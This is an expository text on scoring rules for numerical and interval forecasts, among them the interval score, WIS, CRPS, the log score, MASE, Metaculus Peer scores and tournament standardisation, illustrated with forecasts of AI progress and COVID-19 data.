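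Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, gives this score in a linear and a logarithmic form. Leaving out his constants for the starting points and the unit, the penalties for an interval that should contain the outcome with probability β are

linear: (1 − β)/2 × (U − L) + miss

log: (1 − β)/2 × ln(U/L) + log miss

When the outcome falls outside the interval, the miss is its distance from the nearer bound, L or U, in the original units, and the log miss is the logarithm of the ratio between the outcome and that bound. Both are zero when the outcome falls inside the interval. For an 80% interval, the linear penalty is one-tenth of the interval score.

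Suppose a respondent to the survey had given $10 billion to $25 billion as an 80% interval for revenue. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so

- linear: 0.1 × 15 + 5.4 = 6.9, in billions of dollars
- log: 0.1 × ln(2.5) + ln(30.4/25) = 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29

The table compares this with two other intervals, both of which contain the outcome.

| 80% interval | Linear penalty ($B) | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
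| $10B to $25B | 6.9 | 0.29 |
| $20B to $60B | 4.0 | 0.11 |
| $12B to $100B | 8.8 | 0.21 |

The $20 billion to $60 billion interval scores best both in dollars and on the log scale. In dollars, the interval up to $100 billion is so wide that it scores worse than the one that missed. It scores better than that one on the log scale, which measures width as a ratio, because its upper end is only 8.3 times its lower end.

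Greenberg suggests the linear rule for answers of similar size, such as the year of a twentieth-century event, and the log rule when the main task is to get the order of magnitude right. The log penalty doesn't depend on the unit, but like log-ratio error, it can't handle zero or negative values.

### Greenberg's Order of Magnitude rule

Greenberg chose neither rule for his app, which trains people to judge their own uncertainty on thousands of practice questions. In testing, users found proper interval scores confusing. They could lose points even when their interval contained the answer, and they scored no higher when the answer fell in the middle of the interval than when it fell at the edge. People who admitted ignorance by giving an extremely wide interval got a huge penalty. One terrible answer could also wipe out all the points a beginner had earned.

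His Order of Magnitude rule fixes most of this. If the true answer falls inside the interval, the forecaster earns up to 10 points, with more for a narrow interval and for an answer near its geometric middle. If the answer falls outside, the forecaster loses about 10 points for every factor of 100 by which the interval missed, down to a floor of about −57. An extremely wide interval earns close to zero. Before scoring, the app stretches the interval by 40% at each end, so that an answer on the edge still earns something.

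Greenberg acknowledges that the rule isn't proper. The hypothetical forecaster's honest 80% interval is M/6 to 6M, but she would maximize her expected score by reporting roughly M/10 to 12M, which she thinks has a better than 90% chance of containing the outcome. The rule also gives partial credit for near misses. The $10 billion to $25 billion revenue interval would earn 2.1 points out of 10, because the rule stretches its upper end to $35 billion.

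This is a reasonable trade-off for a training game, particularly since the app also shows users how often their answers are right. The rule would be bad for a contest with prizes, because careful entrants would learn to overstate their uncertainty.

### The weighted interval score

One interval gives only two points of a distribution. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for K intervals as

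WIS = (½ × |outcome − median| + sum of (α/2 × interval score)) / (K + ½)

Each interval has its own α. Suppose the survey respondent had also given a median of $16 billion and a 50% interval of $13 billion to $20 billion. In billions of dollars, the parts are

- median: ½ × 14.4 = 7.2
- 50% interval: 0.25 × (7 + 4 × 10.4) = 12.15
- 80% interval: 0.1 × (15 + 10 × 5.4) = 6.9

They add up to $26.25 billion, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of $10.5 billion. A respondent who gave only the point forecast of $16 billion would get a score equal to its absolute error, $14.4 billion. The ranges improved the score even though neither contained the outcome, because they put some probability closer to it.

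An evaluator can also split the weighted interval score (WIS) into penalties for wide intervals, for forecasts that were too high and for forecasts that were too low. This shows whether a forecaster scored poorly because of wide intervals or because of bias.

### The continuous ranked probability score

With more and more evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which uses the whole predictive distribution. For every possible threshold, take the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome being at or below it. Subtract 1 if the outcome was at or below it and 0 if it wasn't, and square the result. The CRPS is the sum of these squares over all thresholds:

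CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than x, y is the actual outcome, and the term in braces is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent form that is easier to compute from simulated values:

CRPS = (average distance from the forecast to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two random draws from the forecast)

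For a point forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, so an evaluator can compare point forecasts with distributions.

The CRPS has the same unit as the quantity, so it has the same problem with scale as absolute error. If the hypothetical forecaster's beliefs are exactly right, her expected CRPS is 1.8 times her median. If she had the same relative uncertainty about the costs of two training runs, with medians of $10 million and $1 billion, she would expect scores of $18 million and $1.8 billion, so the larger run would almost entirely determine her average.

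### Scoring after taking logarithms

As with point forecasts, the remedy is to use logarithms. The evaluator takes the logarithm of the outcome and of every value in the forecast, then computes the CRPS or WIS as usual. For an interval, the evaluator takes the logarithms of its two ends. The score stays proper because only the quantity being forecast has changed, for example from revenue to the logarithm of revenue. For a point forecast the result is the absolute log-ratio error, and for a distribution it measures how well the forecaster predicted the growth rate. The hypothetical forecaster's expected score becomes 0.79, whatever the size of the run.

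Bosse and colleagues show that taking the logarithm after computing the CRPS, rather than before, makes the score improper. In their simulation, the true distribution is lognormal with a σ of 1, but the forecast with the best logged score has a σ of 0.9, so forecasters score better by understating their uncertainty. Dividing forecasts by the later outcome also tends to make the score improper, but dividing by a value already known when the forecasts were made, such as last year's revenue, does not.

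The table shows how the hypothetical forecaster and her more confident colleague score for three outcomes.

| Score | Outcome M/10 | Outcome M | Outcome 10M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS in FLOP, hypothetical forecaster | 0.76M | 0.43M | 6.68M |
| CRPS in FLOP, colleague | 0.74M | 0.10M | 8.65M |
| CRPS of the logarithm, hypothetical forecaster | 1.57 | 0.33 | 1.57 |
| CRPS of the logarithm, colleague | 2.06 | 0.10 | 2.06 |

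If the outcome is M/10, the colleague scores slightly better in FLOP, even though she gave a run that small only about a one-in-40-million chance. The hypothetical forecaster gave it a one-in-twenty chance but scores worse because she also put some probability on very large runs, which are many FLOP away from the outcome. On the log scale, the hypothetical forecaster scores clearly better at both extremes.

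### The European Forecast Hub experiment

Bosse and colleagues scored seven COVID-19 models on both scales, and the models' rankings by average score differed noticeably between the two. The forecasts came from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where teams submitted weekly forecasts of reported cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, which were the median and the ends of 11 intervals. The data covered 92 weeks, from March 2021 to December 2022, and the analysis included only models with forecasts on at least 46 dates.

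They used the WIS and added 1 to every count before taking logarithms. Because some forecasts were missing, they compared models in pairs, dividing one model's score by the other's on the forecasts both had made. They then took the geometric mean of each model's ratios.

A square-root transformation evened out the scores less well than logarithms did. It left the expected score for a forecast of 100,000 cases more than ten times as high as for a forecast of 10, compared with about twice as high under logarithms.

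For case forecasts, switching to the log scale changed two models' scores most. ILM-EKF, which tended to overshoot, did better. The hub's simple baseline model did worse because it often gave substantial probability to zero cases, and a range that reaches down to zero is extremely wide on a log scale.

In Germany, the hub's combined forecast missed the start of an upswing in July 2021, when cases were still low. That barely affected its score in case counts but made its score on the log scale much worse. Its errors around the peak of May 2022 had the opposite effect.

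Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting log-scale scores alongside the usual ones and asking the people who use the forecasts which errors matter to them. Their data were cleaner than most because they dropped about 13% of the observations as anomalies, along with a few wildly wrong forecasts (under 0.2% of any model's total) that would have distorted the averages. They say a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts.

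### Scaled CRPS

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, propose a different fix, which keeps the original units but divides by the forecaster's own stated uncertainty. Let g be the CRPS she should expect if her distribution is right. The scaled CRPS is

½ × (1 + CRPS/g + ln(2g))

If the score were only the CRPS divided by g, a forecaster could shrink every penalty by claiming enormous uncertainty. Adding ln(g) prevents this. If the CRPS she really expects is e, then e/g + ln(g) is lowest when g equals e, so she gains nothing by overstating or understating her uncertainty.

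Bolin and Wallin tested the scores on simulated data whose volatility rises and falls over time. They generated 500 series of 600 values and checked how often each score ranked the true model above one with the wrong volatility. The scaled CRPS did almost exactly as well as the log score, but the ordinary CRPS did considerably worse because the most volatile periods dominated its average.

In the training-run example, the scaled CRPS ranks the two forecasters in the same order as the log-scale CRPS. If the outcome is M/10, the scaled CRPS is 1.35 for the hypothetical forecaster and 1.60 for her colleague. Bosse and colleagues object that the scaled CRPS does not measure relative error and has no straightforward interpretation. A log-scale CRPS of 1.57 is as bad as a point forecast that missed by a factor of exp(1.57), or 4.8, but a scaled CRPS cannot be converted this way.

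Bolin and Wallin also give an example where the effect of scale should be kept. If each county's disease count depends on its population, weighting all counties equally counts each person in a small county more heavily than each person in a large one.

### The log score

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecaster gave to the outcome. Over independent questions, her log scores add up to the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to all the outcomes together.

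The log score depends on the unit, because densities do, but the differences between forecasters' scores don't. The density of a quantity y equals the density of its natural logarithm divided by y, so switching from FLOP to the logarithm of FLOP changes every forecaster's score by ln(y). An evaluator who uses the log score therefore doesn't have to choose between the original and the log scale.

The price is a very harsh penalty for overconfidence. On the log scale the two forecasters score as follows.

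| Forecaster | Outcome M/10 | Outcome M | Outcome 10M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical forecaster | 2.61 | 1.26 | 2.61 |
| Colleague | 14.98 | 0.05 | 14.98 |

If the outcome is 10M, the colleague falls 12.4 points behind on the log score, because she gave that outcome a density more than 200,000 times lower. She gains only 1.2 points on a question where the outcome is exactly M, so she would need more than ten such questions to make up the loss. Under the log-scale CRPS, she would need about two.

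If a forecaster gives the outcome zero probability, her log score is infinite. The FluSight influenza challenge, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, avoided this by capping the penalty at 10. Bracher and colleagues point out that the cap makes the score improper. Once an outcome is so unlikely that the cap applies, a forecaster loses nothing by moving all of its probability to other outcomes.

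The log score also ignores distance, so it gives no credit for probability placed close to the outcome but not on it. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed, when the actual need is 190.

| Forecast | Mean | 95th percentile | Log score | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 60 | 118 | 9.37 | 103.9 |
| G | 80 | 128 | 9.69 | 87.8 |

F gets the better log score because it is more spread out and so gave slightly more probability to exactly 190, but G gets the better WIS because it was closer overall. A hospital that had prepared for G's pessimistic case would have had more beds, so the WIS is the better guide here. There is a good case for the log score if the aim is to learn which model of the world is more plausible.

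The log score depends on the density at the outcome, so an evaluator can't compute it from a few quantiles. If a quantity can only take certain values, forecasters can also exploit a density score by putting tall, narrow spikes on those values, as Gneiting and Raftery report happened in a 2005 machine-learning contest. Cybench scores, for example, are multiples of 2.5%, so a forecaster could put a spike on each multiple. An organiser can prevent this by asking for the probability of each possible score instead of a density.

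### When more capable models forecast worse

The choice of score can reverse a conclusion about AI. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared the forecasts of 29 language models, ranked by Epoch AI's index of general capability. The models gave five quantiles for each quantity, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the paper scored them with CRPS in the original units.

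One set of questions came from simulated games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. The models read a report on a game's state and forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or population. More capable models tended to do better for the nearest forecast date, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and accuracy. They tended to do worse for the furthest date, where the correlation was −0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02.

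To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention stopped them, and similar series that grew linearly before a crash. They then tested real data. The table gives the correlations between model capability and accuracy, where a negative number means that more capable models did worse.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Artificial epidemics | −0.62 |
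| Straight-line growth with a crash | +0.61 |
| US house prices, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
| US measles, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Modern US influenza | +0.14 (not significant) |

The reversal appeared where growth was faster than linear and the trend could break. More capable models recognised the exponential trend and extended it further, which raised their 90th percentiles but hardly moved their 10th. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation but still extrapolated the trend, giving medians about seven million times too high.

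Scores based on a single threshold hid the problem. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the result (1 or 0). On yes-or-no questions about the same games, it improved with capability, with a correlation of +0.45. It still improved with capability when the researchers derived the probabilities from the models' own quantiles, so the question format wasn't the cause. Threshold questions about AI quantities have the same limitation. Two forecasters who both give a 60% chance that someone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP get the same score, even if one of them thinks 10^30 is quite likely.

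Merrill and colleagues recommend CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at several high thresholds. Their measles data suggest that the Brier option requires some thresholds well above the expected range. They tested nine thresholds, the highest of which only a tenth of outcomes exceeded, and more capable models did better at every one. These thresholds were too low to capture the damage from probability placed on values larger than almost anything that occurred.

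Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the trend had broken in each, so we can't tell from them how often models fail this way in practice. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season before the vaccine. Telling the models what they were forecasting helped in several cases, and for COVID-19 it made the correlation positive. Most of the tests on real data kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, but in the strategy game the reversal was, if anything, stronger among models that reasoned normally.

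The unit of scoring matters too. Sixteen weeks ahead, the measles outcome exceeded the models' 90th percentile about 79% of the time, so most forecasts were too low. More capable models were better calibrated at that percentile but had worse CRPS, because in case counts a few huge overshoots outweigh many forecasts that were several times too low. Scoring the logarithms would penalise both kinds of miss, and might shrink or remove the reversal. The paper's one check on a log scale can't show whether it would, because it covers a separate comparison of four Llama models and takes the logarithm of the CRPS after scoring instead of transforming the forecasts first.

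## What forecasting tournaments use and recommend

A forecasting tournament has to combine scores on many questions into one ranking. This is difficult because the questions have different units and some are much harder than others. A forecast that is off by a factor of two may be excellent on one question and poor on another.

A single question can dominate a plain average of percentage errors. On the carbon-capture question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the superforecasters' forecast was 32 times the outcome, a percentage error of 3,100%. The domain experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes, 60 times the outcome, a percentage error of 5,900%. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the tournament's questions. If it had averaged percentage errors over 38 numerical questions, and the experts had been exactly right on the other 37, their mean absolute percentage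 error (MAPE) would still have been 155%. The superforecasters would have scored better, at 130%, even if they had been off by 50% on each of the other 37.

### The M-competitions

Researchers who compare statistical forecasting methods met this problem first. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) published the results of the first large competition between such methods in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*. The organisers changed the main error measure several times over the series, known as the M competitions.

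| Competition | Results | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| M | 1982 | MAPE, squared error and average rank |
| M3 | 2000 | sMAPE and average rank |
| M4 | 2018 | sMAPE and mean absolute scaled error (MASE), combined |
| M5 | 2020 | Scaled squared error for point forecasts, scaled quantile error for distributions |

With MAPE, the organisers could average over series with different units, but the score changes if the forecast and the outcome swap places. sMAPE removes that asymmetry, and Hewamalage and colleagues say this is why it was popular in the early competitions.

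M4 kept sMAPE despite the criticism it had attracted, and added MASE, which divides a forecast's error by the typical past error of a naive forecast. The organisers divided each measure by the value that a simple benchmark method achieved, and averaged the two ratios:

overall score = ½ × (sMAPE / benchmark's sMAPE + MASE / benchmark's MASE)

A score below 1 means that the method beat the benchmark, which repeated the last known value after adjusting for the seasons.

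M5's data were daily sales of products at Walmart. Many products sell nothing on most days, so their median daily sales are zero, and absolute error would have rewarded forecasts of zero. M5 used squared error instead, which rewards forecasting the mean, a more useful number for a shop that has to order stock. For forecasts given as distributions, M5 scored each percentile separately. At the 90th percentile, for example, the penalty per unit of error is nine times as large when the outcome is above the forecast as when it is below.

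### Dividing by the error of a no-change forecast

Armstrong and Collopy compared error measures on annual and quarterly economic data in 1992. They judged root-mean-square error too unreliable for comparing methods across series. For tuning a model, they recommended dividing each absolute error by the absolute error of a no-change forecast and taking the geometric mean of these ratios. For choosing between methods, they recommended the median ratio when there are few series and the median absolute percentage error when there are many.

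The AI Digest survey shows why it avoided the ordinary mean. The table divides the median forecast's error by the error of a forecast that repeated the starting value.

| Question | Miss of the median forecast | Miss of the no-change forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 0.7 points | 38.7 points | 0.02 |
| RE-Bench | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| OSWorld | 12.6 points | 48.1 points | 0.26 |
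| SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 points | 25.9 points | 0.27 |
| Cybench | 20 points | 47 points | 0.43 |
| Combined revenue | $14.4B | $25.7B | 0.56 |
| Public concern | 1.375 points | 0.175 points | 7.86 |

The median forecast beat the no-change forecast on six of the seven questions. The median of the ratios is 0.27 and the geometric mean is 0.28, but the arithmetic mean is 1.35, which suggests that respondents would have done better to predict no change. The arithmetic mean is high because public concern hardly moved, so the no-change forecast was almost perfect and the ratio for that question was very large. If the outcome for public concern were 1%, as in the single monthly reading that Cotra cites, the arithmetic mean would fall to 0.49.

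The median and the geometric mean also have weaknesses. The median ignores the size of the worst misses. The public concern forecast could have been ten times further off without changing the median, and a forecaster who knows that the median decides the contest can neglect three of the seven questions. The geometric mean is very sensitive to near-perfect forecasts, and a single exact forecast makes it zero. If the FrontierMath forecast had missed by 0.01 points instead of 0.7, a difference nobody would care about, the geometric mean would have dropped from 0.28 to 0.15.

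Armstrong and Collopy also suggested limiting extreme ratios to a fixed maximum and minimum. The result then depends on the limits. A maximum of 10 leaves the survey's mean at 1.35, and a maximum of 2 lowers it to 0.51.

Every comparison with a no-change forecast also needs an accurate starting value. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly surveys about AI. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours by 2030. The survey gave the current share as 2%, a figure from an early version of an economics paper, which a later version revised to about 4.1%. If the 2030 share turns out to be 10%, the median forecast's error of 8 points would equal that of a no-change forecast from 2%, but would be 36% larger than that of one from 4.1%.

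### MASE and exponential growth

Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in 2006 as a standard way to compare accuracy across series. It avoids the public-concern problem by dividing by the naive forecast's average error over the whole past record, instead of its error on the one occasion being scored:

MASE = average absolute error of the forecasts / average absolute change between consecutive past values

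The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the forecasts' average absolute error by the average absolute error that always predicting no change for the next period would have produced on past data. It can handle outcomes of zero, and its divisor is zero only if the past values never changed. A MASE below 1 means that the forecasts had smaller errors on average than the no-change rule had in the past.

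This interpretation assumes that past changes were about as large as future ones, which is false for a quantity that grows exponentially. Suppose a quantity has quadrupled every year, with past values of 1, 4, 16 and 64. The changes are 3, 12 and 48, which average 21. A forecaster extrapolates the trend to 256, and the outcome is 512. She misses by 256, so her scaled error is 256/21, or about 12.

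The same calculation on logarithms gives a more sensible answer. Each past change is ln(4), or 1.39, and her error is ln(2), or 0.69, so the ratio is 0.5. She was off by a factor of two for a quantity that normally changes by a factor of four.

| Forecast | Outcome | Scaled error | Scaled error on logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 512 | 12.2 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 128 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| 64 (no change) | 256 | 9.1 | 1.0 |

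In the last row the quantity grew exactly as it always had. The no-change forecast should therefore score 1. It does on logarithms, but it scores 9.1 in the original units.

The scaled error also depends on the length of the record. If the evaluator finds data for two earlier years, with values of 1/16 and 1/4, the average past change falls to 12.8. The scaled error of the forecast of 256 against 512 then rises from 12 to 20, even though the forecast and the outcome are the same. Computed on logarithms, the scaled error stays at 0.5. Hewamalage and colleagues similarly criticize evaluators who divide a series by its own mean, because this does not remove the effect of scale when the series has a strong trend.

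The divisor also measures the naive forecast's past errors only one period ahead, so a forecast for several periods ahead can score badly just because it was harder. Even on logarithms, if growth is steady, a no-change forecast scores 2 at two years ahead and 3 at three. Hyndman and Koehler suggest calculating the naive forecast's past errors over the same horizon as the forecast being scored. But an AI benchmark that is two years old has very few past two-year changes to average.

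Several business contests have scored the logarithms directly. Hewamalage and colleagues list a Walmart contest on sales in bad weather and a contest on restaurant visits, both of which used the squared log error. A contest for the grocery chain Corporación Favorita did the same, but gave perishable goods a weight of 1.25 because the organisers cared more about them.

Hewamalage and colleagues nonetheless doubt that log errors suit comparisons between datasets with different scales. Their doubt is justified for the formula they use, which adds 1 to the forecast and the outcome and so makes the error depend on the unit again. Even without the added 1, log errors need to be adjusted for how hard each dataset is to forecast, for example by dividing them by past volatility, as Farmer and Lafond do.

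### Ranks

An organiser can avoid scales altogether by ranking the entrants on each question and averaging the ranks, as the first M-competition and M3 did. M3 also reported how often each method beat a benchmark. The survey's median forecast beats its benchmark 6 times out of 7, or 86%.

Ranking can also combine metrics that disagree. Tabataba and colleagues scored their six flu forecasting methods on eight features of an epidemic, such as the height and timing of its peak, using six error measures. The rankings often differed between measures even for a single feature, and no method was best across all features and measures. The researchers recommend a "consensus ranking" that combines the separate rankings and gives more weight to the features that matter most to the user.

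However, ranks discard the size of the errors. Suppose one forecaster is off by a factor of 1.9 on nine training-cost questions and by a factor of 1,000 on a tenth, while a rival is off by a factor of 2 on all ten. The first forecaster ranks ahead on nine of the ten questions, but her average absolute log-ratio error corresponds to a factor of 3.6, compared with 2 for her rival. Ranks also depend on who else enters, so adding a weak entrant can change the order of two stronger ones.

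Prizes for first place can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose nine rivals have forecast the largest training run, with answers spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from M/2 to 2M, and only the closest answer wins. If the hypothetical forecaster, whose 90% interval runs from M/10 to 10M, reports her median of M, she has about a 5% chance of tying for first. If she reports 2.1M, she has about a 30% chance of winning outright, even though her expected log error rises from 1.12 to 1.27.

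### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts future events, bases its scores on the log score because one of its main goals is to forecast rare events with large consequences. On Metaculus, higher scores are better.

On a question with a numerical answer, a forecaster enters a probability density over a fixed range. Her log score is the natural logarithm of the density she gave to the outcome, with densities scaled so that a flat forecast over the whole range has a density of 1. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site adds 0.01 to every density, so one very confident mistake can't produce an infinitely bad score, and limits the density to about 35.

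Metaculus derives two scores from the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat one, which scores zero. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Its published limits on numerical questions are ±408, which implies that Metaculus halves the difference on these questions.

The Baseline score measures improvement over a flat forecast, which is very different depending on whether the question's axis is ordinary or logarithmic. Suppose a question about the largest training run allows answers up to 1,000M. On an ordinary axis that starts at zero, the flat forecast gives outcomes above 10M a 99% chance. On a logarithmic axis from M/1,000 to 1,000M, it gives each factor of ten the same probability, so outcomes above 10M get a one-third chance.

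The limit on density causes more trouble on the ordinary axis, because a 90% interval must cover at least 2.6% of the axis, which there is 26M. The hypothetical forecaster's interval is 9.9M wide, and her colleague's, which runs from M/2 to 2M, is only 1.5M wide, so neither could enter her beliefs. Both could on the logarithmic axis, where even the colleague's interval covers a tenth of the range.

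The added density of 0.01 also reduces the penalty for overconfidence. If the outcome is 10M, the colleague falls only 4.6 points behind on the logarithmic axis, compared with 12.4 under the ordinary log score. The colleague could recover that loss with about four questions whose outcome is exactly M, instead of more than ten.

Metaculus scores outcomes beyond a question's range more crudely, as yes-or-no questions, using only the total probability that the forecaster placed outside the bound. If the range stops at 1,000M, a forecaster who expected 2,000M and one who expected a million times as much can get identical scores.

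### What Peer scores reward and hide

The Peer score adjusts for question difficulty by subtracting other forecasters' log scores from a forecaster's own. Everyone's log score is low on a hard question, so she isn't penalised for attempting it. The others' scores don't depend on what she reports, so subtracting them doesn't change her incentive to report her true beliefs.

But Peer scores on any question add up to zero, so they can't reveal an error that everyone shares. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a tournament with only superforecasters, the average Peer score would be zero however much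 they underestimated progress.

In a Metaculus tournament, a forecaster's rank depends on the sum of her Peer scores, and a question she skips counts as zero. Her share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum. Metaculus describes the method as essentially proper if the tournament has enough independent questions. AI questions are often far from independent, because one unexpectedly good model can raise the scores on many benchmarks. Metaculus typically reduces the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament.

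Metaculus also averages each score over the time the question was due to stay open. If the question resolves early, the remaining time gets a score of zero. Otherwise, when a question can only resolve early if the event happens, a forecaster could improve their score by giving the event a high probability at first and lowering it towards the deadline.

This rule is needed to keep forecasters honest, but it means that a correct forecast of unexpectedly rapid AI progress adds little to a forecaster's total. For example, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. If Metaculus had opened this question with 14 years to run and AI had solved one of the problems after ten months, a forecast of 60% would have earned a Baseline score of about +26 for those ten months and zero for the following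 13 years, an average of less than +2.

Peer-style comparisons work well for measuring one group against another. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The bots' head-to-head score, where zero is a tie, was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, the last of which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the choice of bots changes the score by more than the gap between the best bots and the professionals.

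### Standard deviations in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Another way to put questions on one scale is to standardise the scores. The usual method subtracts the participants' average score on a question and divides by the standard deviation of their scores. A result of +1 then means one standard deviation better than average on any question.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports accuracy in the XPT in standard deviations. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that gap is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would be the 3rd percentile on the same curve.

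Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

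The groups nearly tied overall but differed clearly on AI. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Question | Superforecasters' probability of the outcome | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

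Both groups underestimated progress, the experts by less. The experts' average log-score penalty on these four questions is 1.55, against 2.60 for the superforecasters. The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times that of the superforecasters. This ratio overstates the evidence in the experts' favor, because the four outcomes share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models. Still, these four questions are a better guide to whom to trust about AI than the average over all 38.

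The tournament was also an attempt to settle a disagreement about long-run risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. Short-run accuracy didn't help show which group was right, because it was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risks.

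Another weakness of standardising is that each score depends on how much the group's errors vary. Suppose three people forecast revenue of $15 billion, $16 billion and $17 billion, and the outcome is $30.4 billion. All three missed badly, but their errors are so similar that the third is 1.2 standard deviations better than average. If a fourth person forecasts $200 billion, the spread of errors grows so much that the first and third are only 0.03 standard deviations apart. Standardising the log errors instead keeps them 0.23 apart.

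Dividing by the spread of the other forecasters' scores can also affect incentives. The spread depends on the outcome, and weighting a score by something that depends on the outcome generally changes which forecast is best to submit. The Peer score avoids this because it subtracts the others' scores without dividing by their spread.

### Percentiles from an expert panel

LEAP asks its experts for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile on numerical questions. This is enough for a quantile score like the one in M5, which is proper for each percentile. For example, suppose an expert expects AI to assist 18% of work hours, with a 25th percentile of 9% and a 75th of 30%, and the outcome is 40%. Her penalties in percentage points are

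- 25th percentile: 0.25 × (40 − 9) = 7.75
- median: 0.5 × (40 − 18) = 11
- 75th percentile: 0.75 × (40 − 30) = 7.5

Ranking only the medians would discard the information in the other percentiles. Murphy and colleagues estimate that 49% of the variation in LEAP forecasts comes from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts.

However, a quarter of each expert's probability lies above the highest number she reports, and three percentiles can't show how far up it reaches. This is a serious gap for AI quantities because forecasters can differ enormously about extreme cases. Early evidence suggests that the upper end deserves attention. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI's benchmark results outpaced most of the panel's near-term forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected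 a best score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems.

### Forecasters who answer different questions

Few people answer every question in a long tournament, and someone who answers only the easy ones will have a better average score. *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute corrects for this when ranking AI models, by estimating how hard each question was and adjusting the Brier scores accordingly. For questions taken from prediction markets, the market's Brier score measures the difficulty. For the rest, the institute fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of an effect for the forecaster and an effect for the question.

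Suppose the average Brier score is 0.30 on a hard question and 0.05 on an easy one. A forecaster who scores 0.25 on the hard question did 0.05 better than average, while one who scores 0.08 on the easy question did 0.03 worse, even though the second has the better raw score. Adjusting for difficulty this way requires enough forecasters to answer overlapping questions, because otherwise a high average score could mean either a hard question or a weak group of forecasters.

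### Where forecasting researchers agree and disagree

Researchers broadly agree with Gneiting that evaluators should announce the metric beforehand or say whether they want a mean or a median. Hewamalage and colleagues report two stricter positions. One is that evaluators should not score the same forecasts with several metrics, since each metric has a different best forecast. The other, from Kolassa, is that a forecaster facing several metrics should submit a separate forecast for each.

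M4's combination of sMAPE and MASE breaks that rule, although the conflict between them is often small. If a forecaster's beliefs are lognormal, the median is the best forecast under both. Combining MAPE with squared error would be much worse. The hypothetical forecaster's best forecast is 0.14M under MAPE and 2.66M under squared error, so any single number would do poorly on at least one.

Hewamalage and colleagues defend the use of several metrics. They cite evidence that different metrics tend to favor the same methods when the sample is large, and that training a model on one metric and testing it on another makes little difference. They also describe a model that forecast more accurately after its developers tuned it to a mixture of MAPE, RMSE and MAE. They argue that checking forecasts against several metrics is a sensible precaution in a business.

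These findings are less reassuring for AI forecasts, because the XPT has scored only 38 questions and the AI Digest survey had only seven, and because metrics differ more when errors are larger. Reporting several metrics can still be a useful check if the organiser says in advance which one decides the ranking.

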